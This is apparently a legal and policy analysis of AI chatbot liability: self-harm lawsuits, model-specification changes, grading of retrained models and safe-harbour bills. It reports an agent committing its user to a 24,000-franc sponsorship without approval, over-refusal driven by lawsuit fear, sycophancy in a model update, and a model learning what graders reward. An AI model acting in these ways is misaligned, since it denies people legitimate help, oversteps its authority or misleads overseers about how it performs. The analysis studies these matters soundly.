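Together, the plaintiffs propose at least five duties. A chatbot should interrupt conversations about self-harm, refer the user to human help, verify the user's age, avoid fostering dependence and never pose as a clinician. In the petition attached to the Superior Court of California order, the plaintiffs' lawyers complained, with slight exaggeration, of a "complete lack of regulatory or industry oversight or safeguards".

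| Proposed duty | In writing when Sewell died (February 2024) | Added by the time Adam died (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt conversations about self-harm | Nothing specific to chatbots | Nothing specific to chatbots |
| Refer the user to human help | Nothing specific to chatbots | OpenAI's own model specification |
| Verify age | IEEE 2089, on digital services for children | IEEE 2089.1, on online age verification |
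| Avoid fostering dependence | General guidance on AI risk | NIST's profile for generative AI; IEEE 7014, on simulated empathy |
| Never pose as a clinician | State licensing laws, written for people | No change |

All the technical standards and guidance in the table were voluntary. NIST's profile, published in July 2024, listed emotional entanglement with AI as a risk but did not specify at what point a chatbot should discourage a lonely teenager from talking to it. OpenAI's model specification, its own statement of how its models should behave, could help show what the company thought reasonable. The federal law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13, and both boys were older.

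New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Both laws took effect after both deaths, New York's in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. If courts treat these laws like technical standards published after an accident, the plaintiffs could use them only to help show that a safeguard was feasible.

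Referral to human help is the easiest of the five duties to defend as reasonable care. Search engines had displayed crisis lines for years, and OpenAI's defence depends on ChatGPT having detected the subject and suggested help. The harder question in *Raine* is whether ChatGPT should have done more.

### When to interrupt

The Raines asked for a court order that would make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when they turn to self-harm or suicide methods. Such a system would also end conversations with people who are not in danger. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve someone in danger. A detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the rest, which is 999 conversations. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged conversations would involve someone in danger, and the others would include conversations with novelists, nurses and grieving relatives.

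How much this matters depends on the response to a detection. Displaying a helpline number takes a few seconds of the other 999 users' time, so under the Hand formula even a poor detector would justify it. Ending the conversation imposes a greater burden, especially on a frightened person with nobody else to talk to, and calling the police imposes a greater one still. A sensible norm would therefore require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures.

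In *Raine*, more than 200 messages from one teenager were allegedly flagged. That would be much stronger evidence than a single flag and hard to dismiss as noise, though a novelist might also set off many flags. The allegation resembles the evidence in *Benavides* that Tesla had recorded the driver's 23 strikeouts and kept letting him back in. Sewell's last messages raise the opposite problem, because they contained no obvious warning words and only someone who knew the earlier conversations could have seen the danger.

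This puts two of the plaintiffs' demands in some tension. The petition in the coordinated cases objects to ChatGPT's persistent memory, which it says stored intimate details and deepened users' dependence. But a system meant to detect danger that builds up over weeks needs some record of those weeks. OpenAI could perhaps keep a separate safety record that does not make the chatbot seem more like a friend.

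Jurors would judge in hindsight, after reading a single conversation in which an interruption might have saved a life. They would not see the conversations in which interrupting would have driven away someone who needed to talk.

### Medical advice, delusions and threats to others

Some plaintiffs in the 2026 suits seek different norms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

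These plaintiffs want more than a ban on posing as a clinician, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice without claiming any credentials. If a court compared ChatGPT with a doctor, experts would testify about what competent doctors do. If it followed the mushroom case, there might be no liability at all. The best norm is probably between the two, such as explaining how a medicine works but leaving dose changes to the prescriber. Refusing every medical question would also harm people who cannot easily see a doctor.

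Other plaintiffs want chatbots to stop confirming delusions. In July a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drew him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Two more suits concern Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT endorsed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI's failure to stop the second of these suits does not mean a court has accepted the allegation.

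This norm would be hard to write as a test with a pass mark, because some people's relatives really do spy on them and a chatbot has only the user's account. The chatbot could at least avoid confirming accusations it cannot check.

A Florida case extends the dispute to whether OpenAI should have warned others about a user. A woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Since the 1970s, California courts have required psychotherapists to protect people their patients seriously threaten, but a therapist knows each patient. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to rely on automated flags, and false alarms could send police to innocent people's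 homes.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They want to enforce a norm of honest marketing, so they may not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

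The states also object that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. A company can't identify children without collecting some information about age, so it would need a method that reveals little else. According to the complaints, OpenAI also claimed age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. If so, the company will find it harder to argue in *Raine* that use by a 16-year-old was unforeseeable.

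With nine states suing in their own courts, OpenAI could face nine different answers to much the same questions.

### Settlement before precedent

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

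A settlement sets no norm, though it may well be the best outcome for a grieving family. No judge or jury decided whether the app was defective. Other developers cannot tell whether the defendants settled because of the missing age checks, the therapist characters or what their internal documents would have revealed at trial. Character Technologies and OpenAI have since changed how their products treat teenagers, but no court told them which changes reasonable care required.

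Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's ruling, but it does not bind other courts, and it decided only what Garcia could try to prove. An appeal court could have set a binding precedent, but defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at that stage, as the free speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE had urged an immediate appeal, as had two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The case settled before an appeal court ruled on the speech question.

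No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026. The closest comparison is social media litigation, where Stan counts $375 million in verdicts. Some courts in those cases have also treated an app's design separately from its content, which should encourage chatbot plaintiffs. But jurors in a chatbot case would have to judge sentences that the defendant's own software wrote, whereas other people write most of what appears on social media.

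## How standards and lawsuits change what developers train models to do

When a lawsuit or a new law demands that a chatbot respond differently to suicidal teenagers, the developer usually writes the rule into its model specification and turns it into example answers and grading criteria for training. It then tests the trained model and decides whether to release it. Somebody has to interpret the rule at each step, so the released chatbot may not behave as a court or legislature intended.

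### OpenAI's self-harm rule, from text to release

OpenAI has rewritten its rule on self-harm several times. The Raines' lawyers set out the early history in their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson et al., 2025). In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user requested content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The lawyers describe this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the rule they quote is narrower. For example, it doesn't cover a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless without requesting such content.

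OpenAI took a different approach in its first Model Spec, published in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Under that spec, the model should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". The February 2025 *Model Spec* (2025) kept this approach and stated that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines allege that OpenAI removed self-harm from a list of disallowed content in that version, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). But TIME describes the list as new, which would mean that OpenAI left self-harm off it rather than removed it.

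In October 2025, six months after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI revised the spec again to ask for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. That instruction is too vague to train on. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company also writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and separate good answers from bad ones. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. OpenAI then used post-training, which is further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI left the taxonomies out of its announcement, so outsiders could not read the most detailed version of the rule.

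A model's behaviour sometimes changes before its specification does. OpenAI released the retrained model on 3 October and announced the new wording on 27 October. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that much of the writing translates existing work on behaviour, safety and policy. Legal and communications staff comment on drafts, and one of the spec's stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". Legal pressure could easily influence the text at this stage, but outsiders can rarely tell which edits came from a lawyer.

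OpenAI tested the new model on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and had software grade the answers. The new model scored 91%, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. Because of how the conversations were chosen, the remaining 9% does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated answers on these subjects agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so if a jury has to decide what a careful chatbot would have said, it may hear good experts disagree.

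OpenAI's pre-release tests already covered self-harm, and by November 2025 OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores that show improvement but no minimum that a model must reach, so readers can't tell what OpenAI would have considered too dangerous to release. Writing about the next model, GPT-5.1, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

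### What the companies changed, and why

Developers can change what a model tends to write by training it differently, but not by changing the product around it, such as by adding age checks.

| Date | Change | Type | Evidence of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adjusts its model for minors and adds clearer notices that characters are not real | Training and product | Announced the day Garcia sued; timing only |
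| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Training | Followed a second lawsuit within days; timing only |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Product | Announced as a plan the day the Raines sued; timing only |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains its default model to handle distress | Training | OpenAI cited recent cases, but had begun the work earlier |
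| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s and adds age checks | Product | The company cited news reports and regulators' questions |
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for under-18s to its spec and starts predicting users' ages | Training target and product | OpenAI cited expert guidance |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from ChatGPT | Product | OpenAI cited low use |
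| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Training and product | OpenAI cited developmental science and expert guidance |

The best evidence that the cases influenced OpenAI is *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it posted on the day of the Raines' lawsuit. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. This shows that the cases brought the announcement forward, but not that they caused the retraining, because OpenAI had been training its models not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023 and was already working on emotional reliance.

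The Raines' lawyers call the parental controls cosmetic, because they depend on parents finding and using them. Age prediction answers part of this complaint. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT treats users as under 18 if it is unsure of their age, and adults can then verify theirs. Age prediction is also necessary for the training to work as intended, because a model trained to treat teenagers differently needs information about which users are teenagers.

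OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) shows how much the norm had changed in a year. When talking with teenagers, ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Garcia had demanded similar limits from a different company. OpenAI has also released teen safety policies for other developers to use, which could help turn one company's rules into industry custom.

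Tesla's changes are easier to attribute, but more clearly to regulators' demands than to the verdict. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger alerts and suspensions for inattentive drivers. It disagreed with the regulator's analysis but made the changes, 20 months before the *Benavides* verdict. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence over the name "Autopilot". By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing there.

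Tesla has not publicly attributed any change in its driving software to the verdict. In December 2025, four months after the verdict, Elon Musk said that the newest version of Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system than McGee's, would let drivers text in some traffic. If the jury wanted Tesla to be stricter with distracted drivers, this change would make it more lenient instead.

### Will a patch work outside its test?

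*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026), gives reason to doubt that the natural response to a lawsuit over one conversation, training the model on similar conversations, is enough. In their experiments on older Claude models, training on cases close to a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. The model seems to have gained more from learning why to behave well than from practising the right answers.

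OpenAI's October results allow a rough comparison. The company tested the new model with automated graders and asked clinicians to compare its answers with those of the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Failures on automated test, August to October | Reduction | Reduction in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 39% |
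| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 42% |

The automated tests show the smallest improvement on self-harm, while the clinicians saw the largest improvement there. The two comparisons start from different models, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI had said GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the comparison with GPT-4o should show more improvement, not less.

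One likely explanation is that OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around its models' known failures. It also used the same taxonomies to train the model and track its performance. Such a model could learn what the graders reward without improving as much in clinicians' judgment, which would fit what Kutasov and colleagues found. Clinicians may also be stricter, or have seen harder conversations. Their results still show a real improvement, and OpenAI estimates a 65% reduction in bad answers about self-harm in actual use.

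The experiments on Claude concerned a model's own misconduct, not its answers to people in distress, so they apply to these patches only by analogy. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. A convincing check would use conversations that outsiders wrote after training finished, and would include dangers not mentioned in the lawsuit, such as a user who plans to stop taking an essential medicine.

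### What standards have changed

Technical standards have had much less visible influence on how language models answer. In its announcements about self-harm and teenagers, OpenAI credits clinicians, psychologists and its own spec, but no technical standard. Anthropic was certified under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how its model Claude should answer a particular question. There seems to be no public example of a developer changing a language model's answers to meet a technical standard. Process standards could still affect answers indirectly if a required risk assessment uncovers a danger that the developer then trains the model to avoid.

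It is also early, because the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Driving rules have directly changed how car software behaves. UN Regulation 79, on steering, limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² in cars that steer themselves within a lane. In May 2019 Tesla restricted Autopilot's steering in Europe to comply, and warned owners that the software might no longer manage some bends. Sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is speed and r is the radius of the bend, so at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) the software cannot take a bend with a radius below about 257 metres. American traffic law had a similar effect in February 2022, when Tesla, after meetings with the federal regulator, disabled a feature that had let nearly 54,000 cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

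Both rules were legally binding, which partly explains why Tesla followed them, but they were also easy to turn into software. The car already measures its speed, so a programmer can set a maximum or require a full stop. A language model has no setting for how much it encourages dependence, so the developer has to train it on examples and can only make a bad answer less likely. This may be one reason companies facing lawsuits often turn to product changes, such as age checks or one-hour reminders, which can work as fixed rules.

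Statutes may be starting to push chatbots in the same direction. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break. ChatGPT for Teens has break reminders and cues that identify it as AI. But OpenAI introduced break reminders before the law passed and did not mention the law when it launched the teen version.

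### Refusals, warnings and silence

Liability can also make a model worse. If a chatbot helps someone hurt himself, the family may sue, but a nurse whose legitimate question about overdoses goes unanswered will rarely have an injury to sue over. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore train its model to refuse too many legitimate requests, which is known as over-refusal.

OpenAI treats excessive caution as a failure. The April 2025 version of its *Model Spec* lists as violations a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and a moralising answer about buying a dog from a breeder. But the main score in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum records only whether an answer avoided disallowed content. A model that refused every request would score 100%, and OpenAI reported no test for over-refusal alongside that score. The clinicians' ratings protect better against over-refusal,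 since clinicians could mark down a cold refusal.

OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. Everyday replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. This is reassuring for ordinary uses such as homework and recipes, but it doesn't show much about how the summaries affect a novelist or grieving parent who raises suicide for a good reason. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms.

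The Raines' lawyers want OpenAI to restore the 2022 refusal rule. That might have stopped ChatGPT from helping Adam plan his death, but "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to someone who has just said they feel suicidal. It would be safer to refuse information about methods but keep talking with the person about how they are. Even a stricter product can aim for this. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) suggests in its headline that the subject is banned, but OpenAI's principles for teenagers call for extra care, encouragement to seek offline support and, in an emergency, referral to crisis services.

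Warnings are an easier way for developers to protect themselves. For risky situations, the February 2025 spec recommended a disclaimer about the model's lack of expertise, followed by generic safety advice. This may help the company defend itself against a claim that it failed to warn users. But if the same disclaimer appears in every answer about a headache, people will probably stop reading it, even when the headache is serious.

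The third side effect is that developers become reluctant to write risks down. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations. Parents and other developers needed to know this. Within two months the Raines' lawyers were quoting the statement as proof that OpenAI had hidden a known flaw. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to say less next time, although keeping quiet about a known danger could support a failure-to-warn claim. California also lets plaintiffs use later safety measures as evidence in strict liability claims, so the Raines may be able to cite the October retraining to show that a safer ChatGPT was feasible.

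### A company's own rules as evidence

Plaintiffs can use a published specification against the developer whether or not the model followed it. The Raines' lawyers argue that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicide, which broke OpenAI's rule against doing so. They also argue that OpenAI's instruction never to quit the conversation was itself a defect, because it led ChatGPT to keep him talking. Both arguments can be true, because a model can follow one instruction while breaking another. The lawyers use the 2022 refusal rule to suggest that OpenAI had abandoned a safer design.

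OpenAI's best reply is that the spec is a target. It has written that the spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", and that it usually aims up to three months ahead. Models do depart from the spec. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, which the spec opposes. That update came after Adam's death, so it can't explain what happened to him.

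A jury might accept that training a model to follow a new rule takes time. It would probably be less forgiving if the company had measured a dangerous gap between the rule and the model's behaviour for a year and kept selling the product. OpenAI now publishes tests of how well its models follow the spec, which could help expose such a gap. The spec can also help OpenAI, because jurors can judge the company against a reasonable rule written before the accident instead of relying only on hindsight.

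How much a specification reveals depends on how it is written. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters. A breach of a principle that calls for judgment is harder to prove than a breach of a fixed rule. But the explanations also show which dangers Anthropic had considered, which helps a plaintiff prove that harm was foreseeable.

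Microsoft's draft code, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (2026), is more definite. It says Microsoft's models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it had not yet used it in training. If one of its agents bypassed a security control this year to finish a job, an injured customer could not claim that Microsoft had tried and failed to train the agent to follow the code, but could still use the draft to show that Microsoft had foreseen the danger.

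All this gives companies a reason to publish vague specifications or none. Doing so would give them limited protection, because a company needs some written rules to coordinate its staff, and plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Keeping those rules secret would mainly prevent outsiders from pointing out a bad rule before it hurts someone.

Courts could also give less weight to what a developer wrote and more to the design of its AI system. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose treating a system's safety architecture as indirect evidence of how much care its developers took.

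### The "Reasonable Agent"

A more detailed proposal of this kind concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) begins with a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal but not this way of reaching it, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

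Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would give the developer four duties. Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe it and get the user's approval, which would have stopped the sponsorship. The agent must show its sources and uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice, and during long tasks it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goals. The developer or the company running the agent must also keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission for some technical operations, and wants similar checks for actions with financial or legal consequences.

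The standard appeals to courts because a judge can find out whether an approval step existed without understanding the inside of a neural network. It also suits a recent California law that stops defendants from escaping liability just because an AI acted autonomously. But a feature can exist without working, so a developer could add a vague approval screen and claim to have met the standard.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal, that it is based on American law, and that users may get used to approving everything. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 is a serious mistake. The user will see one about every 100 days, after clicking "yes" to roughly 2,000 harmless requests. Asking only about large or irreversible actions would help, but someone would have to set the threshold.

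The company that keeps the records is often the one being sued, which creates a conflict of interest. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against the company. This would give companies a good reason to keep complete logs, but for a companion chatbot it could mean storing teenagers' most private conversations for years.

The standard is weakest when the user's own goal is dangerous. Yao applies it to a scenario, based partly on *Garcia*, in which a companion chatbot drifts towards encouraging self-harm although the user never asked it to. Checking whether the chatbot is still pursuing the user's goals might catch that. But Adam Raine allegedly asked ChatGPT for help planning his suicide, and the same check could have concluded that ChatGPT was still pursuing his stated goal.

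## Proposals to make certified compliance a defence in court

A developer can test its model, follow a technical standard and keep good records, and still not know whether a jury will think it did enough. Several American bills from 2025 and 2026 aimed to reduce this uncertainty. Under them, a state would license private organisations, usually called independent verification organisations, to check AI systems against safety standards. Developers could choose whether to submit a system. If a system passed and later injured someone, its developer would have a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions.

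The strongest protection is immunity, which ends the claim however careless the developer was. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff shows otherwise. The weakest version only lets the jury hear about the verification and decide how much it matters. Successive versions of one California bill proposed each of these within about eighteen months.

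### How California's SB 813 lost its immunity

Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI, backed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The March 2025 version of the bill made certification a defence to any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it protected others besides the developer. A taxi company could notice serious faults in certified driving software, send the cars out anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become a verifier itself.

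In April McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care that protected only the developer. A plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption". The presumption would have added little protection, because plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, and a credible expert's testimony would have been enough to overcome it.

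By January 2026 SB 813 no longer contained even the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a bill to create a state commission on AI standards and lists no rule about liability. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney agreed in July to add a sentence about lawsuits. In August the legislature removed the commission from the bill, and Governor Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September.

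GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers, and audits remain voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone audited the system under a standard identified through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Hurwitz and Lu's survey found that American courts already treat most written standards this way, so this provision probably changes little in negligence cases. It could matter more in strict liability cases, where a judge might otherwise doubt that an audit of a company's internal controls had anything to do with the product. The provision covers unsuccessful audits too, so a plaintiff could presumably use a critical report that the developer had ignored.

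The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case someone sued. It wanted the law to state that going without an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The law prevents liability based solely on failing to meet one of the identified standards, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from mentioning the missing audit. The Alliance is probably right about the pressure to buy audits, though anyone who thinks audits make AI safer will see that pressure as a benefit. Its other complaint, that the law does not specify who decides whether a standard counts as "identified", is harder to answer, and courts may have to settle the question case by case.

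### Ohio's stronger version, and what other states did

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would protect developers far more. The attorney general would license verifiers to check AI systems for particular risks. If a verified system then caused an injury of the kind the verifier had checked for, the court would presume that the developer, or the company using the system, was not liable.

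The plaintiff could rebut this presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases, and only by proving misconduct from a fixed list. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, breaking promises made to it, hiding newly discovered risks from it and failing to make the corrections it ordered. The plaintiff must also prove that the misconduct caused the injury. Ordinary negligence is not on the list, so a developer that was careless but honest with its verifier would win. For most purposes, the presumption therefore works like immunity.

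The bill was still in a House committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. It will lapse unless it passes before the legislature's two-year term ends this month.

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have enacted an immunity or presumption for verified AI. Connecticut is setting up a pilot programme with up to five verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and Virginia ordered only a feasibility study (Virginia General Assembly, *CHAPTER 426*). Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, so it does not need to offer developers an incentive to undergo them (Cooley, 2026).

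### Older presumptions in Utah and Michigan

Utah already rewards compliance in court. Under its product liability statute, a court presumes that a product was not defective if, when the manufacturer adopted the product's design and testing methods, they conformed to the government standards for its industry. Utah's highest court has held that a plaintiff can rebut this presumption by showing that a defect is more likely than not. Plaintiffs have to show that anyway, so the presumption mainly gives the manufacturer a helpful jury instruction.

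A Michigan statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the part of the product that allegedly caused the harm met the relevant government standards. Breaking such a standard creates no presumption of negligence. In 2023 the legislature repealed the state's stronger defence for FDA-approved drugs, which had stood for more than 25 years, and left drug companies with the ordinary presumption.

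Both states' presumptions depend on standards that a government set or approved, so neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a private verifier's approval would trigger them. Ohio's bill would give more protection than these statutes do and would base it on a private organisation's judgment, although the attorney general would first have to license the organisation and approve its plan.

One advantage of the Ohio bill is that it would require the system to be verified at the time of the injury, which gives the developer a reason to keep its verification current. In Utah, protection depends on the standards in force when the company designed the product, so an old design stays protected after the government tightens the rules.

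### One precaution under three rules

An invented example shows how each rule affects a developer that has already met the standard. A company makes robots that lift patients in care homes, and a verifier has approved them. Each year there is a 4% chance that a bad software update will injure many patients at once, causing a loss of $50 million. Trying each update in a few homes first would cost $1 million a year and cut that chance to 1%, but the verifier's standard does not require it. These trials would reduce the expected annual loss from $2 million to $500,000. The saving of $1.5 million exceeds their cost, so under the Hand formula reasonable care requires them.

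Assume that the company cares only about money and will never lose in court if it runs the trials. If it skips them, its expected payment is $2 million times the victims' chance of winning. The percentages below are guesses. The presumption has two rows because its strength matters so much.

| Effect of meeting the standard | Victims' chance of winning if the company skips the trials | Expected payment | Cheaper choice |
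|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 80% | $1.6 million | Run the trials |
| Presumption, rebutted by any good contrary evidence | 60% | $1.2 million | Run the trials |
| Presumption, rebutted only by clear and convincing evidence | 20% | $400,000 | Skip them |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | Skip them |

The incentive disappears when the victims' chance of winning falls below 50%, because the trials cost $1 million, half of the $2 million at stake. A precaution that cost only $200,000 would still be worth buying at any chance above 10%, so companies would have a reason to take it even under the strong presumption. Under immunity, no precaution beyond the standard would be worth buying, however cheap it was.

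Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that even a conditional legal shield would weaken companies' incentive to do more than the rules require, and could freeze safety practice at an early stage, when nobody knows much about what works.

But a presumption can also prevent waste. Suppose the trials would cut the risk only from 4% to 3%, saving an expected $500,000. Reasonable care would not require them, because they cost $1 million. But if hindsight led juries to side with the victims 80% of the time, the company would still run the trials to avoid paying an expected $1.6 million. A strong presumption would prevent this, but it would also stop the company from running trials that are worth their cost, because it applies however useful the missing precaution was.

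A real company has other reasons to be careful, such as its reputation. Under Ohio's bill, it would also have to tell the verifier about newly identified risks, and the verifier could then order the trials. This disclosure requirement is the best answer to the example, since it lets an expert add the missing precaution before anyone gets hurt. But it works only if the company knows about the risk, and a company that never looks for further risks has nothing to disclose. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar point about companies that use certified AI, saying they would have been better off not examining it too closely.

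### Marchant's partial shield and partial sword

The law professor Gary Marchant has proposed something more modest for self-driving cars, which Ronen Avraham reviewed for the online journal Jotwell in February 2026. Marchant would use existing technical standards, such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600, rather than create new verifiers. Conformity would give a manufacturer a partial shield, counting in its favour on negligence and design defect and usually protecting it from punitive damages. Failure to conform would be a partial sword, which plaintiffs could use as evidence of carelessness. Avraham describes both effects as rebuttable presumptions, although Marchant mostly treats conformity as evidence that courts should admit and take seriously.

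Marchant hopes that this would give manufacturers a reason to commit publicly to standards that their own engineers helped write. A full shield against punitive damages would have reduced what Tesla owed in *Benavides* from $243 million to about $43 million. The victims would still have received their compensation, and in the care-home example, the company would still face an expected payment of $1.6 million if it skipped the trials. Of all the proposals, this one seems to encourage compliance the most while least weakening the incentive to go beyond the standard.

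Compliance might not have protected Tesla. Marchant accepts that courts sometimes award punitive damages against a company that met every standard but knew about a remaining danger and did nothing, which is close to what the plaintiffs argued in *Benavides*. It is also unclear how a jury would treat a company that followed two of the standards and ignored a third. Most of these standards also let the company set its own safety limits.

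Avraham has proposed complete immunity for doctors who follow approved clinical guidelines. The organisation that writes the guidelines would take on the liability, and would have to pay if they turned out to be inefficiently dangerous, even if nobody knew better at the time. Avraham thinks it would be riskier to give carmakers full immunity because they are large firms that influence the standards they would be following. Unlike his scheme for doctors, the first version of SB 813 did not transfer the developer's lost liability to anyone. A careless verifier could at worst lose its designation.

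### Is it better to decide beforehand?

The main argument for these proposals is that experts should define reasonable care before an accident happens. Fathom asks readers to sympathise with a juror who must decide whether an AI company chose the right tests ten years earlier, when the field was new. It argues that the technology will have changed so much by then that other companies will learn little from the verdict. Fathom accepts that plaintiffs need to be able to take their cases to court and that the right balance is hard to find.

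In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, whom Fathom describes as one of its fellows, considered a safe harbour for companies that follow industry best practice. He liked that companies could decline it. A start-up with a better safety method could use that method instead, buy insurance and defend any lawsuit without the safe harbour. This partly answers the concern that relying on custom penalises innovators, although a start-up that has rejected the recognised standard may find insurance hard to get.

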